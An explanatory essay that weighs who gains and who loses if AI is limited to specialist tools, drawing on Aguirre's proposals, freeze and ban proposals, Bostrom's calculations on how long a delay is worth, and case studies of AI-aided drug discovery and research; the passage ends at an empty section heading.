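# Who bears the costs and who gains if AI is limited to narrow systems

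## What would a narrow-only policy restrict, and against what are its losses and gains counted?

Some AI systems do one job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or looking for tumours in an X-ray. Others, especially chatbots, handle questions and tasks in almost any subject, and the largest AI companies are trying to extend them until they can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A narrow-only policy permits specialist systems and forbids or postpones general ones above some level of capability. Its supporters want to keep most of AI's benefits for medicine, science and daily life while lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. The policy would also cause losses, which may fall on people other than those it protects.

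### Specialist tools, general assistants and general AI

A specialist tool is an AI system built for one domain, however good it is there. The usual example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Developers make such a tool by choosing a task, defining a score for success and adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until the score rises. The results can be surprising, but the range of behaviour is predictable because the tool cannot do unrelated tasks, such as booking a flight.

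A general assistant handles questions and tasks across most subjects. Developers trained ChatGPT, the best-known example, largely to predict text. Because text reflects nearly everything people do, the system picked up abilities its developers had not foreseen.

General AI would do most intellectual work at or above human level. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of a single hospital system that reads all incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and draws up the staff rota, doing each task as well as the hospital's best specialist. As of March 2025, Aguirre knew of no system that could do this. Superintelligence is general AI that far exceeds human level.

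Anthony Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. His essay is the most detailed case for building tools in place of general AI, yet he does not draw his line between narrow and general. He asks how a system scores on three properties:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. A self-driving car qualifies and GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, does not.
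- **Generality:** it does many kinds of task, including ones its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold does not.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies, and so does o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company had announced shortly before Aguirre wrote. GPT-4 does not.

On his account, the danger comes from combining all three properties, because a system with all three can replace people wholesale and escape their control. The rules therefore get stricter with each property in which a system is strong. A system weak in all three faces no requirements. A system strong in one may need a safety review before release, depending on its use. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority and then present a safety case, a documented argument that the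 risk of major harm stays below a set level, for outside auditors to check. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve the plan before training begins, and the developer must guarantee control, including an off-switch that nobody can remove.

Aguirre also proposes stricter liability for makers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. They would pay for any harm their systems caused, even if no one was at fault, and their executives could face criminal charges for the worst failures. Makers of weak, narrow or passive systems would keep the ordinary, milder rules. Aguirre hopes companies facing these terms will decline to build full general AI until they can make it safe.

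He wants to prohibit superintelligence outright, and he ties the prohibition to computing power, measured in FLOPs (single additions or multiplications). Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOPs, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOPs per second, until an international agreement lifted the cap. Training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs, so the cap left room for models trained with ten to a hundred times as much computation.

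Aguirre's proposal puts AlphaFold, a specialist tool, in the same tier as GPT-4, a general chatbot, because each has one strong property. "Narrow-only" describes the proposal loosely, since a good deal of general AI would stay legal. Aguirre also admits in a footnote that the border is unstable, because pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and a very capable general system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. An assistant with expert skill and broad scope already has two of the three properties. If its maker then trains it to act on its own for hours at a time, it gains the third and becomes restricted, even though its users still have the same product.

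### Three strengths of the policy

Campaigners who talk about stopping at tools can mean quite different rules, and who loses depends on the rule. Three versions, labelled (a), (b) and (c), cover most of the range.

Version (a) bans only superintelligence and keeps today's general assistants. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for this kind of ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch that October. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the statement would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The organisers explicitly favour AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and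 education. They define superintelligence as any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Aguirre reserves the word for systems that far exceed the combined expertise of humanity. A ban based on the organisers' definition would therefore apply sooner and cover some systems that Aguirre calls general AI.

Version (b) freezes general systems at a set level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a freeze. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing models but would not get better ones. The limit is a thousand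 times lower than Aguirre's, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, already exceeded it. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, so a cap alone would not stop general systems from improving. The coalition would therefore also restrict research into general AI. The agreement explicitly exempts self-driving cars and other single-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

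Version (c) would allow only specialist tools and shut down the general assistants already in use. Neither Aguirre's scheme nor the freeze would require this, but it is the literal meaning of "narrow AI only", and it shows the largest losses the policy could cause. Aguirre's scheme falls between (a) and (b). It would ban the most capable systems, place a heavy burden on general AI just below them, and leave assistants at about human level free to operate under supervision.

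| Version | What people keep | Benefits it takes away | When the loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ban superintelligence | Specialist tools; today's assistants and better ones up to the line | Whatever only superintelligence could deliver, perhaps including some cures | Years ahead, at an unknown date |
| (b) Freeze general systems | Specialist tools; assistants at the frozen level | The losses under (a), plus more capable assistants and the services built on them | With the next generation of models |
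| (c) Specialist tools only | Specialist tools | The losses under (b), plus the help with writing, coding, study and advice that people get from assistants now | At once |

The losses under (c) include those under (b), which include those under (a), but the policy affects different people differently. A student who relies on a chatbot as a tutor loses the tutor under (c), loses a better tutor under (b) and may notice nothing under (a). A patient with an incurable disease loses a cure under all three versions if only superintelligence could find it, but may lose it under none if researchers with specialist tools would find it anyway. Version (a) thus removes only future services, though these could be the largest loss of all. Version (c) would also affect people who don't use chatbots. Programmers now write much of their code with general assistants, and some of that code goes into specialist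 tools, so banning the assistants would probably slow the development of the narrow systems the policy is supposed to spare.

### How to count a loss

A forgone benefit is one that would have come without the policy but is delayed, reduced or lost under it. Much of the disagreement about the policy comes from people comparing it with different worlds. The right comparison is with what would happen without the policy, including both the progress and the accidents that general AI would bring. Version (a) seems to take nothing away when compared with today's world, because nobody yet has what it withholds, while any restriction looks indefensible next to a future in which AI cures every disease and nothing goes wrong.

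The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that forgoing superintelligence is not a safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He is right to count the deaths that would occur under a narrow-only policy. By the same reasoning, a cure developed without the policy counts only to the extent that people are still alive to take it.

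The losses also depend on whether benefits are delayed or lost permanently. In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre grants that curing all diseases will take longer without general AI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can wait until the technology is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy it, whereas a catastrophe would leave no second chance. Other proposals would also impose a delay, of varying length. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for controlling AI development through international institutions, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Scher and colleagues say the delay could last decades. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for ending its ban but no date, so the ban would be permanent if scientists never reached a consensus or the public never gave its support.

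A simple calculation by Bostrom shows how much the result depends on the alternative used for comparison. He supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by holding everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only alternative is never to build it, building it at once raises average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 40 is about 3 per cent of 1,400. The 1,400-year figure rests on an assumption about medicine that nobody can check. But even under that assumption, the answer changes when Bostrom allows for building superintelligence later, after more work on safety. When the initial danger is substantial, waiting is often better, typically for less than ten years.

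However, Aguirre's "almost everyone" obscures the permanent loss to people who die during the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, some 62 million people die each year. AI would not have saved all of them, but those it would have saved get nothing from a cure that arrives after their death.

Finally, a benefit can exist without reaching a given person. A new drug does nothing for a patient whose clinic cannot buy it, with or without a policy on AI. What a person loses is therefore the value of the benefit to her, multiplied by the drop in her chance of receiving it in time:

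loss = v × (q₀ − q₁)

Here v is the value of a benefit to a person, q₀ is her chance of receiving it in the comparison world, and q₁ is her chance under the policy. In an invented example, a treatment would give a seventy-year-old woman ten more years, and a narrow-only policy lowers her chance of living to receive it from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. She loses two expected years. A man of the same age with the same illness, but without access to a good hospital, might see his chance fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, an expected loss of about five weeks. His loss is smaller because his chance was already low, so the smaller loss doesn't mean he is better off.

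Weighing such losses against safety requires a view about whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, we judge a choice by its effects on people who exist or will exist whichever way we choose. Bostrom uses this view in his calculation, which is why deaths during a delay count for so much. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, even if the choice determines whether they ever live. The loss from extinction is then far greater than the lives of those who die in it.

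Counting losses and gains also requires choosing when to judge the policy. Analysts can judge it ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by how people actually end up. A healthy thirty-year-old may gain ex ante if the policy lowers her risk of dying in a catastrophe by more than it lowers her chance of a cure she may never need. If she then falls ill and dies of something that general AI would have cured, she has lost ex post.

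### The size of the risk reduction

On the other side of the account stands safety. Let p₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe in the comparison world and p₁ the chance under the policy. The reduction in risk is

r = p₀ − p₁

and the letter r will stand for it throughout. Nobody knows its size. The estimates people quote are mostly guesses at something close to p₀, and Scher and colleagues collect several. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 per cent. In a survey from 2023, 38 per cent of the responding researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, on the condition that someone builds AI better than humans at every task. These are judgements by informed people about an event with no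 precedent, and no record of past cases exists against which to test them.

Even an agreed p₀ would not settle r, because p₁ is not zero. A government might run a secret project despite the treaty, a danger the freeze's drafters take seriously. Specialist tools also carry dangers. Aguirre, for example, would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. Bostrom warns that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good, in which case r would be negative. The value of r may also differ among the three versions. A stricter rule closes more routes to catastrophe but gives more people a reason to evade it, so version (c) could have a smaller r than version (b) while imposing much larger losses on users.

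## Which benefits would specialist tools keep, and for whom?

If specialist tools can deliver most of what people hope for from AI, a narrow-only policy gives up little, and even a modest reduction in risk could justify it. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" without general AI, because the world already has good scientists. He says nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, and medicine will advance quickly if biologists and chemists get powerful tools.

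However, he uses the word "tool" broadly. He would keep general assistants that answer questions without acting on their own, and he suggests joining limited components, some AI and some ordinary software, into a larger system that people can monitor. His claim is therefore much easier to defend for version (a), the ban on superintelligence, or version (b), the freeze on general systems, than for version (c), which allows only specialist tools.

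### Four kinds of benefit

AI's promised benefits fall into four groups: prediction in a single data-rich domain, access to scarce expertise, research that AI does by itself across many fields, and cheap labour of every kind. Some of these depend on generality much more than others.

Specialist tools are best at prediction in one domain. With enough examples of right answers, developers can train a system to forecast the weather or find a tumour in an X-ray, and being able to write letters as well would not make the system more accurate. Researchers with good data benefit first, followed by patients with well-studied diseases. All three versions of the policy would keep nearly all of these benefits, although tools would probably improve more slowly under (c).

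Access to expertise matters most to people who cannot reach or afford a doctor, lawyer or tutor. Where there is no radiologist, a system that reads chest X-rays can do part of the job. But patients rarely have a problem that fits one tool. A woman with a cough may also have diabetes, a dusty job and a hospital letter she doesn't understand. A general assistant can address all of these in one conversation, though not always correctly. Losing it under (c) could do more harm in poor countries, where experts are scarcest.

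Some of the largest hoped-for benefits depend on AI doing research itself. It would read the literature, propose a cause for a disease, design experiments and revise its hypothesis when they failed. Those with the most to gain are people who have, or will develop, diseases nobody yet understands. A specialist tool can carry out one step, but a person has to choose the next. How much patients would lose under the policy depends on how much slower human researchers with good tools would be than such an AI.

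Of the benefits listed, cheap labour depends most on generality. Specialist systems replace work one task at a time, as self-driving cars do. General AI could take on almost any job done at a computer without a separate development project for each one. The firms that use it would gain first, then their customers if prices fell. Many of those customers also earn wages, which cheap labour could push down.

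### What AlphaFold has achieved

AlphaFold is the best evidence of how much a specialist tool can do. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) reports that AlphaFold has led to predicted structures for 200 million proteins, and that the article describing the method is among the 100 most cited papers of the past decade. The citations show that scientists use the tool heavily. The same publication credits AlphaFold with saving hundreds of millions of years of research time, but that estimate is much less convincing, because no laboratory would have tried to determine most of those structures.

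The predictions have also made other specialist tools possible. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) cites AlphaMissense, which classifies changes in human genes by whether they are likely to cause disease. A doctor could use this classification when a child has an unexplained condition and a genetic test finds a change that nobody has seen before. The article also lists what AlphaFold could not yet do in early 2024, including predicting how a protein binds to DNA or to a drug molecule. Later that year, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts both. A tool can therefore improve a great deal within one domain, and a narrow-only policy would let that continue.

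Biologists have found such tools steadily easier to use. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examines whether AlphaFold led structural biologists, who study the shapes of molecules, to work more with computer scientists, using 2019 as the baseline. The estimated effect was not statistically significant in 2020, which the authors attribute to publishing delays, and it declined from 2022 to 2024. They believe that simpler software, better tutorials and a web version of AlphaFold 3 let biologists use AlphaFold without a computer scientist's help. If they are right, small laboratories with no programmers can now benefit too. Patients benefit only when someone turns a predicted structure into a treatment.

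### From discovery to patient

Rentosertib is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of later life that progressively scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Rentosertib's maker, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, used two specialist AI systems to discover the drug. One searched biological data for a protein that a drug could act on and picked TNIK. The other designed a molecule to block TNIK.

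Insilico Medicine's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the molecule. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of the field, puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* claims an average of 13 months across the company's projects. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, repeats an estimate that discovering rentosertib cost about $150,000, but warns that both this figure and the 18 months come from the industry itself. The comparisons also set one company's projects against an industry average, so some of the time saved may be due to choosing easier targets.

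In the laboratory work that comes next, specialist tools can predict which molecules will be toxic, so researchers have fewer to test. General AI might also plan better experiments or work out why one failed. Neither can shorten the time a drug takes to show its effects in an animal.

Human trials take longer still. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial on 71 patients in China, which followed tests on 78 healthy volunteers. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, patients were randomly assigned to four equal groups, three taking different doses and one taking a placebo, for up to 12 weeks. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reported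 that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 in the placebo group. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to a patient. But each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for a good part of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported similar rates of adverse events in every group, including placebo.

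A larger trial, which began in 2026, aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September and quoted the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, who expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well, which would be 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Even if the company is right that AI saved one and a half to three and a half years at the discovery stage, getting from the start of this trial to approval will take about as long or longer.

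Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to patients. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In two late-stage trials reported in Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026), 61.3 and 51.9 per cent of patients on the drug had improved by at least 90 per cent on a standard psoriasis score after 16 weeks, against 5 and 4 per cent on placebo. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu. Takeda has applied for US approval with results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the regulator should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

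This is strong evidence that the drug works, but weaker evidence for AI. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, which was already on sale, so the computers helped design a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib is the better test of whether specialist AI can find a new way to treat a disease, and nobody will know until the larger trial ends.

Approval does not put a drug into anyone's hands. A company with a patent sets the price, and an insurer, a health ministry or the patient has to pay it. Someone must also diagnose the disease, which for lung fibrosis usually requires a scan and breathing tests. AI can help at every step, but by very different amounts:

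| Step | Help from specialist tools | What general AI might add | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Targets and molecules drawn from existing data | Links between distant fields; odd findings that no tool was built to look for | Collecting data on diseases that few people have studied |
| Laboratory work | Predictions of which molecules will fail | Planning experiments and explaining failures | The reactions of cells and animals |
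| Trials | Forecasts of a trial's outcome; help in choosing patients | A better choice of which drugs deserve a trial | Recruiting volunteers and watching them for months or years |
| Approval | Checks on data | Drafting and reviewing long applications | Legal procedure and the regulator's own judgement |
| Price | Very little | Lower research costs, if competition passes them on | Bargaining over patents and health budgets |
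| Delivery | Reading scans; forecasting demand | Advice to patients and clinic staff | Building clinics and training staff |

General AI could make its largest difference at the trial stage, even though it cannot make a year of treatment pass faster. Most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, often because the theory about the disease was wrong. A system that understood disease far better than people do could keep those drugs out of trials and replace them with better ones. Specialist tools already attempt this on a small scale. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company uses an AI program to predict how trials will turn out. A simulation of the human body good enough to replace most trials would save much more time, but regulators could trust it only after checking its predictions against many real trials.

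### What general systems discovered in 2026

Two announcements in the autumn of 2026 gave an early idea of what general systems can add at the discovery stage. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude, a general assistant, had found a previously unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

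*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a project whose reasoning directly challenges the idea that specialist software is enough. Databases now hold billions of protein sequences, and biologists search them with programs that look for relatives of known systems and sort the results by features chosen in advance. These programs miss anything strange that their designers did not think to specify. A human expert might notice it but cannot read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether a general system could read that many sequences and also notice what was strange.

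*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which about 950 copies of Claude ran for 21 hours. The copies examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One copy noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, beside the gene for a known enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

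Nobody knows yet what the new system does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reported that Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into bacteria and confirmed that they produce small RNA molecules. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that the system can edit genes. The company published its article before outside reviewers had checked it. Any medical use of the discovery is therefore at the very start of the development process that rentosertib has spent years going through.

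Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude found the system on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's Russian account, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты*, adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, his group identified the RNA molecules using the same published experiment that Anthropic later credited Claude with finding. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team cannot see them, and that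 it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right about the training data, but the answer matters less than it seems for the costs of a narrow-only policy. If Mestre is right, people deserve most of the credit, and if Anthropic is right, Claude took less than a day to reach a finding that a human group had been working towards for four years. Either way, people had already found the enzymes, so without Claude's search the discovery would have come later but would still have been made. Mestre had also been working with Claude for three years, so version (c) would have taken away an assistant he chose to use.

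In the second announcement, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased general model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Pro service. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it did not endorse them.

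Mathematics needs no laboratory and no patients, so research by AI should move fastest there, but checking the results has already become the slow part. A computer can verify a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reported that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

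If most of the results prove correct, they will be strong evidence that a general system can do original research across a whole discipline, which no specialist tool has done. They will not show that it can do the same for a disease, because doctors cannot test a theory about Alzheimer's disease by reasoning alone, as mathematicians can with a proof. They have to treat people and wait to see whether the treatment works.

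Whether any of this would be lost depends on the version of the policy. Version (a) would permit both systems if neither counted as superintelligence. A freeze under version (b) would keep Claude at its present level, and perhaps OpenAI's model if its training finished in time, but would rule out their successors. Aguirre's scheme might well put both in its strictest tier, because a system that chooses its own leads, covers many subjects and matches experts combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

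### The patients tools might miss

Aguirre's claim that specialist tools would keep almost all the benefits looks strongest for diseases like psoriasis. Doctors can measure it easily by looking at the skin, and it has enough patients that Takeda expects peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion for its pill to treat psoriasis and a related form of arthritis. Several other effective pills are already on sale or in late trials. People with psoriasis would do well under any version of the policy.

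The claim looks weaker where data are poor. Developers need many examples and a clear score to train a specialist tool. Chronic fatigue syndrome lacks both, because doctors have no blood test for it and studies define it differently. A very rare disease may have only a few dozen known patients. In such cases a good researcher reasons from limited evidence, such as a few case reports, a similar disease in animals, or a mechanism from an unrelated field. Yoon and colleagues' argument about strange sequences also applies here, since a tool built to find known features will miss a cause that nobody has thought of. These patients may lose the most if nobody builds general research systems.

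Specialist tools can still help with rare diseases. Lung fibrosis is rare enough that the American regulator gave rentosertib orphan-drug status, which is meant to encourage work on uncommon diseases. AlphaMissense can assess changes in genes behind conditions that affect very few families, because its developers trained it on proteins in general and did not need thousands of patients with each disease. AlphaFold predicts the structures of a tropical parasite's proteins as readily as those of a human's. A tool's usefulness depends on whether its training covered the relevant biology, and for proteins it usually did.

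Many people who work on neglected diseases would say that what they lack is money. If Insilico really found rentosertib's molecule for about $150,000, a charity could afford a similar search for almost any disease, but the trials would be harder to afford. Companies pay for trials when they expect sales, which is why a company would spend $4 billion on a psoriasis drug and very little on an infection that mainly affects poor farmers. General AI would not give those farmers more money for medicine. Governments could help them now by funding trials or promising to buy a successful drug, and specialist tools would be enough for much of the science. *Keep the Future Human* suggests a public programme of this sort, a national investment in science with AI tools, although Aguirre does not reserve it for neglected diseases.

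The argument from funding is persuasive for diseases that scientists understand but companies ignore. It fails for Alzheimer's disease, on which governments and companies have spent enormous sums for modest results. Funders cannot pay for a trial of the right drug while nobody knows what it is. A system able to do research across many fields might find what researchers using specialist tools have missed. General AI might also make trials cheaper, so that small budgets go further, though it could do little about the cost of hospitals, nurses and months of observation.

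The policy would therefore not always hurt the patients who are worst off today the most. A farmer with a neglected infection has a poor chance of receiving a new drug with or without general AI, because nobody is likely to pay for it. Someone with Alzheimer's disease in a rich country has doctors, insurance and an industry ready to sell her any treatment that works. She would lose far more than the farmer if general AI were the only way to find that treatment.

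## How much would the sick and the old lose from a delay?

If only general AI could find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, a patient would lose a great deal from a delay, though how much depends on how long she can wait. A healthy thirty-year-old would lose very little from a five-year delay because she would almost certainly live through it, but many people with advanced cancer or heart failure would die before it ended. Bostrom has tried to calculate when people alive today would do better to accept some risk of an AI catastrophe than to wait, and by his figures the old and the sick have the most reason to hurry.

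### Surgery for the whole population

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe coronary disease might live for some months without a bypass. Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Her decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long she would live without it, and whether a better surgeon will be available later. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, since everyone now alive will eventually die if superintelligence isn't built.

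Unlike a heart operation, which is done on one patient who has agreed to the risk, launching superintelligence would expose everyone to risk at once, including healthy people and people who had refused.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases the expected remaining life of people alive today, adjusted for its quality, if

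x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's mortality hazard (her chance of dying per year) without superintelligence, and m₁ is her hazard after a successful launch. In this formula only, q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after, not the chance of receiving a benefit. If a hazard never changes, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year means 40 years. The condition comes from comparing q₀/m₀, the value of life without a launch, with (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, the value of life after a success multiplied by the chance of success.

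With quality unchanged, this condition gives Bostrom's 97 per cent limit (1 − 40/1,400). He gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years follow from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07 per cent a year.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. When Bostrom instead assumes that success raises average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

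### The same risk at different ages

Anyone can put her own figures into the formula. Suppose a successful launch would give each person 20 extra years at the same quality of life. For someone who would otherwise live another L years, launching at once is better than never launching if

x < 20 / (L + 20)

Launching raises the expected remaining life of a person with 5 years left if the risk is below 80 per cent, but that of a person with 60 years left only if the risk is below 25 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, launching raises the older person's expected remaining life from 5 years to 12.5 and cuts the younger person's from 60 to 40.

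Poor health, like old age, can give people a reason to hurry. On Bostrom's figures, if success doubled the quality of life as well as adding 20 years, someone with 40 years left could accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, twice the earlier limit. A forty-year-old in constant pain might therefore want to hurry even though her disease will never kill her.

Age makes much less difference if the gain is enormous. If they could gain 1,400 years, the highest risk they would accept is 99.6 per cent for the person with 5 years left and about 96 per cent for the person with 60. Both would rather take almost any risk than see a permanent ban, but they disagree about how long to wait.

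### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom next supposes that society can choose the launch date. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before it arrives. He looks for the date that gives people alive today the longest average life.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. Faster progress shortens long waits, because the danger soon becomes small. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best wait would fall to 3.9 years in the 50 per cent case, though it would rise to 2.6 years in the 20 per cent case. With no progress, waiting wouldn't reduce the risk, so an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 per cent, though at 99 per cent it is better never to launch.

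The results also depend on how people value their future years. In the case where the best wait was eight months, it rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after a launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is just over a year.

As a simple rule, waiting another year helps a person if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. If the wait cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, it helps people whose chance of dying that year is below about 2.5 per cent and hurts people whose chance is higher. In rich countries, people usually reach that level in their seventies, but seriously ill people can reach it at any age.

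Someone with a hazard of 10 per cent a year has a 39 per cent chance of dying during a five-year delay (41 per cent if the hazard applies once a year instead of continuously, as Bostrom assumes). Someone with a hazard of 0.1 per cent has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. The delay also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to about 12 per cent. As a result, the healthy person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 80 to 88 per cent, while the sick person's falls from 80 to 53 per cent.

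Bostrom adds that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He expects safety research to go fastest once a general AI exists but before its developer releases it widely, because researchers can then test the real system. He therefore favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. A freeze on general systems, version (b) of the policy, would stop development earlier, so on his assumptions the sick would wait through the years when waiting improves safety least. But Bostrom assumed these rates of progress without measuring them. His plan also relies on a developer holding back a finished system while its competitors catch up, and he estimates that any current lead is a few months. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

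### What the average conceals

Bostrom assumes that a person has a 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, which never rises with age and leaves 40 years of life on average. Real people's risk is low for decades and then climbs. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people each year, which is less than a third of the rate in his model. He therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

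Putting the real death rate into Bostrom's timing formula lengthens the best wait in the 20 per cent case from eight months to about eleven years. If the death rate rises to 1 per cent as the people now alive grow older, the best wait is nearly nine years. By this calculation, which is not in his paper, a fairly long delay would lengthen the average life of people alive today, even if success brought them 1,400 more years.

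A delay would harm those who die before it ends. At the present rate, more than 550 million people would die in nine years. Most of them would be old or ill when the delay began.

Average remaining life could rise even if a launch killed almost everyone. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people but gave the other 3 per cent another 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that trade on behalf of the whole population, so a higher average is not enough to justify a launch.

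### Longer lives and higher incomes

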